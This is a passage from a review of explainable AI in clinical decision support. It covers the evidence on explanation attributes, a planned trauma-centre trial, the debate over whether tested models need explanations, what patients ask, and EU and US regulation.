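There seem to be no direct tests of the other eight essential attributes (purpose aware, comprehensible, informative, user aware, communicates uncertainty, context aware, faithful and objective) or the other five desirable ones (selected, robust, interactive, transparent and time aware). Some have indirect evidence. The contrast between laypeople and physicians in Xu and colleagues' experiments suggests that explanations should suit their users, but the two groups did different tasks. The concern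 that fluent conversation increases over-reliance is a reason to test interactive explanations, but it isn't evidence that they have this effect.

The most surprising omission is the effect of showing a model's uncertainty, since clinicians want this information. In the study by Wysocki and colleagues, 22 of the 23 professionals wanted to know how uncertain a recommendation was, but the tool could not show this. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, every participant who saw a prediction also saw the AI's confidence, so they could not isolate the effect of showing confidence.

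Researchers have tested the desirable attributes more, partly because many of them are types of explanation that are easy to add or remove. It is harder to make an explanation "purpose aware" for half of the participants while keeping everything else the same. So the lack of evidence for the essential attributes doesn't suggest that the panel was wrong about them.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether the faithfulness of explanations affects clinicians' decisions. They could show one group the real SHAP scores for each patient and another group the scores of a different patient, with the same predictions for both groups. If the two groups decided equally well, faithfulness did not improve the first group's decisions. This could easily happen, since Nagendran and colleagues describe a nonclinical experiment in which poor explanations moved people's answers toward the system's as far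 as good ones did. Faithfulness would still matter after such a result, and developers would have a reason to check it themselves.

### A trial in London's trauma centers

Almost all of this evidence comes from written cases, images and simulations. The registered trial NCT07634185, which cites the Delphi study as background, will follow clinicians treating real patients. DataLookout's *Clinical Evaluation of an AI Risk Prediction System (AI-TRiPS)* (2026), a copy of the ClinicalTrials.gov record, lists Queen Mary University of London as the sponsor and a target of 1,200 participants. The University of Aberdeen, a trial partner, puts the cost at £1.8 million.

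The system shows hospital trauma teams information collected before the patient arrives. It also predicts the patient's risk of death, blood transfusion, kidney injury and coagulopathy, the clotting failure that Kyrimi and colleagues' earlier network predicted. Four trauma centers will start with usual care and switch to the system at randomly chosen times, a design called a stepped wedge. Because more centers will be using the system later in the trial, any general improvement over time could be mistaken for an effect of the system, and the two are difficult to separate with only four centers.

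According to Syfrah (2026), another copy of the record, senior clinicians will estimate each patient's risks and need for blood immediately after the initial resuscitation, and will rate their own confidence and mental effort. The researchers will compare the estimates with what happened to the patients, using measures such as the Brier score. Secondary outcomes include whether clinicians' decisions were appropriate, how the patients fared and whether the system was safe.

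The trial covers more of the four outcomes than most earlier studies. However, clinicians could improve their risk estimates just by repeating the number on the screen, so the secondary results on decisions and patients will be more informative than the primary result. In June 2026, the trial's record listed it as not yet recruiting, and its main data collection should end in June 2027.

The trial compares the whole system with usual care, so it won't show whether the explanations themselves help. Any improvement in decisions could come from the predictions, earlier access to information or something else on the display. Isolating the effect of the explanations would require a third group of clinicians who saw the same predictions and patient data without explanations.

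## Whether a clinical model needs an explanation: patients, ethics and law

Some researchers think a clinical model needs no explanation as long as thorough tests show that it works. If they are right, the panel's nine attributes are essential only when someone chooses to provide an explanation, which should still be clear and faithful.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current explainability methods are unlikely to create trust, provide transparency or reduce bias when a clinician is deciding about an individual patient. They consider internal validation (on data from the same source as the training data) and external validation (on patients from elsewhere) a more direct way to achieve those goals, and they caution against requiring explanations.

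Medical images provide some support for this. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* tested seven heat-map methods against human experts, and all seven were significantly worse than the experts at locating disease. Some of the maps may still have been faithful to the model, since a model can base its output on the wrong part of an image. But a doctor who sees a misplaced highlight can't tell whether the model or the map is at fault.

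Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, object mainly to post hoc explanations. These only imitate the model, and never perfectly, because a perfect imitation could replace it. They give doctors a false impression of understanding the model better, which the paper calls "ersatz understanding".

This objection doesn't apply to every explanation. Rerunning the model with one input changed gives a counterfactual that is exactly true of the model, because it comes from the model itself rather than an imitation. Babic and colleagues suggest letting users request outputs for different inputs. For example, a doctor and the parents of an extremely premature baby could use a decision aid together to see how uncertainties affect the risks and benefits of resuscitation. In the panel's terms, this is an interactive, counterfactual explanation, so these critics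 are recommending two of the desirable attributes.

Babic and colleagues also compare medical AI to prescription drugs. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug but trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts have examined it. However, they report that the FDA had cleared most AI devices as substantially equivalent to a product already on the market, usually without requiring a clinical trial. Their argument is a good reason to do without explanations where strong trial evidence exists, but a weaker one for devices that never had a trial.

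The more recent *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) adds that people find it hard not to read explanations causally. They may then trust a model because its explanation confirms what they already believed, or reject a good model because its explanation conflicts with clinical knowledge.

### Replies from the defenders of explanation

*Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) calls the choice between validation and explanation a "false dichotomy", because a hospital can have both. Kyrimi and colleagues make the same point. This is true, but it doesn't show what an explanation adds to a model that has already passed thorough tests.

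One of Cinà and colleagues' answers is that explanations can help developers discard implausible models before an expensive trial. But discarding a model just because it looks wrong is risky. A surprising pattern can be useful or dangerous, as the reversed effect of age in Carriero and colleagues' simulation and the asthma rule showed, so it is only a reason to investigate.

A better answer is that models can become unreliable after testing, when their input data change, and clinicians who see the reasons for individual outputs may notice. Validation also measures performance over many patients, so knowing that a model is right 95% of the time doesn't help a doctor work out whether it is wrong about today's patient. An explanation that shows a mistyped lactate value might help. Ghassemi and colleagues could reply that clinicians rarely use explanations this way, and the experiments on clinicians'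 decisions give them some support.

Cinà and colleagues accept that heat maps are hard to interpret, because nobody knows whether the model is detecting the kidney that a doctor sees in the highlighted area. They argue that health records are different, since a body mass index or a glucose level has a clear meaning. This distinction is fair when a doctor is checking whether an input is correct, but it doesn't prevent the doctor from mistaking the input for a cause.

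Kyrimi and colleagues also respond to the argument that people accept many things they don't understand. They call it simplistic and potentially dangerous in medicine, and propose regulation similar to that for pharmaceuticals. But regulators approve drugs mainly on evidence from trials, even when nobody knows how the drug works, so the comparison supports the argument they reject. Cinà and colleagues make a better comparison with radiography machines, which hospitals let only specialists operate because the operator has to understand the machine well enough to control the ways it can fail.

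### Why the ethical debate remains unsettled

Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, reviewed 44 papers that took a position on whether explainability should be required. Seventeen supported a general requirement for explainable models or explanation methods, and 27 opposed one, including ten that made the need for explainability depend on the context. Blackman and Veerapen's review of 34 papers, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, also found no consensus.

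The table summarizes four of the disputes in these reviews.

| Subject | For a requirement | Against it | What the dispute depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Critics assert a loss of accuracy but have not shown it | Explainable models may perform worse | The size of the loss for a given task |
| Bias | Explanations can reveal it | Explanations can make biased decisions look justified, and audits can find bias without them | Which method finds more bias in practice |
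| Consent | Patients need to understand advice before they can agree to it | Patients already accept treatments that work in unknown ways | How much a patient has to understand |
| Responsibility | Doctors can't answer for advice they can't check | Doctors can overrule the advice or ask a colleague | How free doctors are to disagree with the model |

Experiments could settle much of the first two disputes, but the other two also depend on values.

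Blackman and Veerapen try to settle the question of accuracy with mathematics. If developers may choose only from explainable models, they are choosing from a subset of all models, so

best accuracy among explainable models ≤ best accuracy among all models

This inequality is correct, but its two sides can be equal. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke model that was as accurate as the most accurate algorithms. The inequality also matters little for post hoc explanations, because they don't change the model or its accuracy.

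On consent, Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors often can't explain an illness either. They cite an estimate that up to two in three patients have a symptom for which doctors offer no biological cause. Doctors also make some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. Demanding more from software would then be a double standard. Supporters of requiring explanations reply that doctors can offer useful information about how they decided. For instance, a doctor who diagnoses by exclusion can list what they ruled out and why, while a risk score alone doesn't include that information.

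Blackman and Veerapen also compare unexplained models to clinical guidelines, where about half of the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an unexplained model's reasoning is hidden, while the experts behind a guideline can state their reasons even when the evidence is poor, and a doctor can dispute those reasons.

People disagree about whether to require explanations partly because they have different uses in mind. Blackman and Veerapen find that supporters of a requirement often assume the model acts alone. Blackman and Veerapen consider the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but are not convinced that an explanation is necessary when a clinician makes the decision.

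A human decision-maker may not be enough when a model helps to ration care. Babic and colleagues imagine a model that estimates kidney damage to decide who is eligible for scarce dialysis machines. They would insist on a readable model, even a less accurate one, because patients are owed a fair procedure with reasons fixed in advance. Blackman and Veerapen would let a person use an unexplained model as one input, because patients could still appeal. But an appeal would be of little use if that person nearly always followed the score.

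Three of the papers in Freyer and colleagues' review share the critics' doubts about post hoc explanation methods but draw the opposite conclusion, that hospitals should use only interpretable models.

### What patients ask

Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, argue that current explanation methods don't answer many questions patients can reasonably ask. They draw on the philosopher John Passmore, who wrote in 1962 that a good explanation depends on what the listener already knows and wants to know. For example, an adult who asks why Jones died already knows that all men are mortal, so telling them this doesn't explain his death.

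Medical staff can make the same mistake. Suppose a patient asks why their ultrasound scan used a contrast agent, and a technician explains that the agent reflects sound more strongly. The patient may have wanted to know whether the doctors suspected cancer or whether the agent had side effects.

Ploug and Holm describe three reasons for asking about a diagnosis that involved AI: wanting certainty before a major decision, being surprised by the result, and suspecting that something went wrong. Carriero and colleagues add the example of a cardiologist who uses SCORE-2, a cardiovascular risk model, and tells a patient that their risk is high. The patient will want to know why and what they can do about it.

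| What the patient wants to know | What would answer it | Closest attribute on the panel's list |
|---|---|---|
| How certain is the diagnosis? | The accuracy of the AI's advice, and why the doctor did or didn't follow it | Communicates uncertainty (in part) |
| Why is it this and not what I expected? | The evidence against the expected diagnosis | Contrastive |
| Can I trust how you reached this? | Who built the system, how they tested it, and whether staff know how to use it | None |
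| Why is my risk high, and what can I do? | The causes of the risk and the effects of the available actions | Causal |

Ploug and Holm understate what current methods can do. They write that most widely used methods explain a system in general rather than individual cases, and they give LIME as the main example, but LIME explains single predictions. They also say that most AI systems are not contrastive. But if a model scores several diagnoses, a program can compare the reasons for any two of them, as in the earlier example of pneumonia and heart failure.

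Their argument is stronger for questions that are not about the model's calculations. Feature attributions cannot show a patient whether the developer had a conflict of interest or why the doctor ignored the AI's advice. A suspicious patient may also want a way to contest the decision, which in some cases could mean a right to a second opinion.

Patients can also catch errors that staff miss. Ploug and Holm describe a patient who learns that the model relies on a test they know they never had. In the earlier example of a ward patient with a misrecorded length of stay, the patient would know when they arrived. This is a practical reason to show patients the data behind a prediction, even if they can't follow the rest of the explanation.

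### Which attributes might move up

A panel that included patients could have produced a different ranking. "Causal" and "contrastive" each got a score of 5 or higher from 23 of the 32 experts. If 13 patients had joined and all of them had scored both attributes that high, each attribute would have reached 36 of 45, exactly the 80% it needed. "Counterfactual" would have needed 23 patients to do so.

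There is a good case for ranking "causal" higher for patients, because those who ask what to do need to know the effects of their options. The same is true of "contrastive" when the result surprises them. The case for ranking "counterfactual" higher depends on the kind of counterfactual. "Your risk would be lower if you were 20 years younger" is true of many models but useless to a patient. A counterfactual about quitting smoking would be valuable, but only with evidence that quitting lowers the risk by about the stated amount. Patients might also want possible actions to be a separate attribute, as some of the experts did.

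These are inferences from the questions patients might ask, and there is much less evidence about which questions they actually ask. Ploug and Holm expect that many patients, perhaps most, will accept a diagnosis without requesting an explanation. Blackman and Veerapen cite research in which patients varied widely in how much detail they wanted, and two citizens' juries whose members trusted accurate systems more than understandable ones. But *Re-focusing explainability in medicine* (Arbelaez Ossa, Starke and colleagues, 2022) cites a survey in which patients were more satisfied and trusting when an explanation was about their own case.

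These findings are compatible, because someone who has to choose between accuracy and an explanation may prefer accuracy but still want an explanation when they can have both. But greater trust doesn't show that the explanation helped the patient decide. *A Proposed Participatory Framework for Explainable AI in mHealth*, a study of health apps, notes that developers design the common explanation methods mainly for technical audiences.

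### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside certification. Article 13 requires developers to make a system transparent enough for the organizations using it to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The system's instructions must include its purpose, accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to over-reliance and overrule it.

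Freyer and colleagues conclude that the Act obliges developers of medical decision support to use either readable models or explanation methods, but the text does not go that far. They quote the 2021 proposal, which required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. The final Act requires them to "properly understand" these, and only as far as is appropriate and proportionate. Article 13 requires information that helps to explain outputs only "where applicable". A developer could therefore argue that good instructions and training are enough for some models.

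Article 86 gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the main elements of that decision. This is close to what Ploug and Holm's patients want to know. However, the right covers only systems listed in the Act's third annex, and being a medical device is not enough to put a system on that list. The list does include systems for emergency triage, eligibility for public healthcare services, and the pricing of health insurance. The right would therefore probably cover a patient to whom a triage model gave low priority, but probably not one whose ward alarm did not go off.

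Under the Act's original timetable, Article 86 and the duties for listed systems were to apply from August 2, 2026, and the duties for medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk duties, until December 2027 at the latest for listed systems and August 2028 for medical devices. Developers should check which dates are in force.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Researchers disputed for years whether this included a right to have an individual decision explained, partly because the clearest wording on such a right is in a nonbinding recital. In a February 2025 case about an automated credit check, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of how the system used their data. The court added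 that it might be enough to tell them the extent to which different data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

That right applies to decisions made solely by automated means. In 2023 the same court ruled that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A clinical risk score that doctors nearly always follow might also count, even though a doctor makes the final decision.

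### The FDA's principles, and what no rule mentions

In the United States, the main document on this subject is a set of transparency principles for machine-learning medical devices, which the FDA published in June 2024 with its Canadian and British counterparts. The principles are not binding. They call for clear communication of a device's intended use, development, performance and, "when available", its logic, in a form that suits the audience, which may include patients. The words "when available" leave room for devices that nobody can explain. (The FDA's treatment of time-critical software is a separate matter.)

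| Source | Main demand | Closest attributes |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Users can interpret the output and use it appropriately | Comprehensible, informative, purpose aware |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers understand the system's limits and can overrule it | Transparent |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Affected people learn the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Comprehensible, user aware, informative |
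| GDPR, as the court reads it | People learn how an automated decision used their data | Comprehensible, transparent, and counterfactual as one option |
| FDA principles | The right information reaches each audience in a suitable form | User aware, context aware, purpose aware |

None of these texts requires an explanation to be causal, contrastive, evaluative, selected, interactive or time aware, or to be robust in the panel's sense. These omissions roughly match the panel's ranking but aren't strong evidence for it, because a law that covers many products has to use general terms.

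More surprisingly, none of them explicitly requires each explanation to be faithful to the model. A regulator could argue that Articles 13 and 14 imply faithfulness, because nobody can correctly interpret an output using a false explanation. An explicit rule would be safer, since a false explanation can still be clear. The closest wording is in the White House's nonbinding *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022), which calls for "technically valid" explanations (quoted in Ploug and Holm).

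The texts also call for information that is not on the panel's list, such as the system's overall accuracy. The accuracy figures in a device's instructions describe many patients, whereas the panel's "communicates uncertainty" refers to the individual prediction. A manufacturer could report overall accuracy in full without telling a doctor how uncertain the prediction is for a particular patient.

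### A minimum that depends on the use

Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues propose a middle way between requiring full explanations and requiring none. Doctors and patients would get enough information to understand what a model's output means for a clinical decision, without necessarily learning how the algorithm works. The basic information would include where the training data came from, which data the model uses, how well it performs, how uncertain it is and where it may be biased.

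In one of their examples, a model distinguishes melanomas from harmless moles very well, but only in good photographs. A doctor who knows this can disregard the result for a blurry picture, and understanding the mathematics wouldn't change that decision. In another, a model judges ovarian cysts from images alone, so the doctor needs to know that it ignores the patient's age, menopausal status and family history.

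The minimum explanation required rises with the stakes. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues would accept less explanation for a model that diagnoses nail fungus than for one that diagnoses heart attacks, and less when a clinician uses the output as just one part of a wider assessment. The stakes can be hard to judge, though. They would also accept less for a model that predicts pregnancy after fertility treatment than for one that diagnoses breast cancer, but a couple deciding whether to pay for another round of treatment might disagree.

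Freyer and colleagues report that some ethicists argue a region with few medical experts could justifiably accept less explainable systems, because the alternative may be no expert advice at all. This is a serious argument for patients who would otherwise go untreated. But such a region also has fewer people who could notice when the model is wrong, so it would need stronger evidence from local patients that the model is accurate.

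Most of the proposed minimum describes the model in general, so a developer could print it once on a label. For the ward deterioration alarm, the developer could list the hospitals that supplied the data and include a warning that patients on oxygen tend to be sicker. A nurse could not learn from the label why the alarm went off for a particular patient, or that someone had mistyped the patient's lactate value. A ward would need to decide whether its nurses use the alarm in a way that requires more than the label.

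A standard that depends on context also lets developers describe the context in whatever way suits them. As a partial remedy, Cinà and colleagues suggest letting developers choose the explanation method but making them justify their choice. A regulator could also ask developers who provide no explanation to justify that decision by stating the intended user, the decision the model informs and the evidence that the user can make that decision safely without an explanation.
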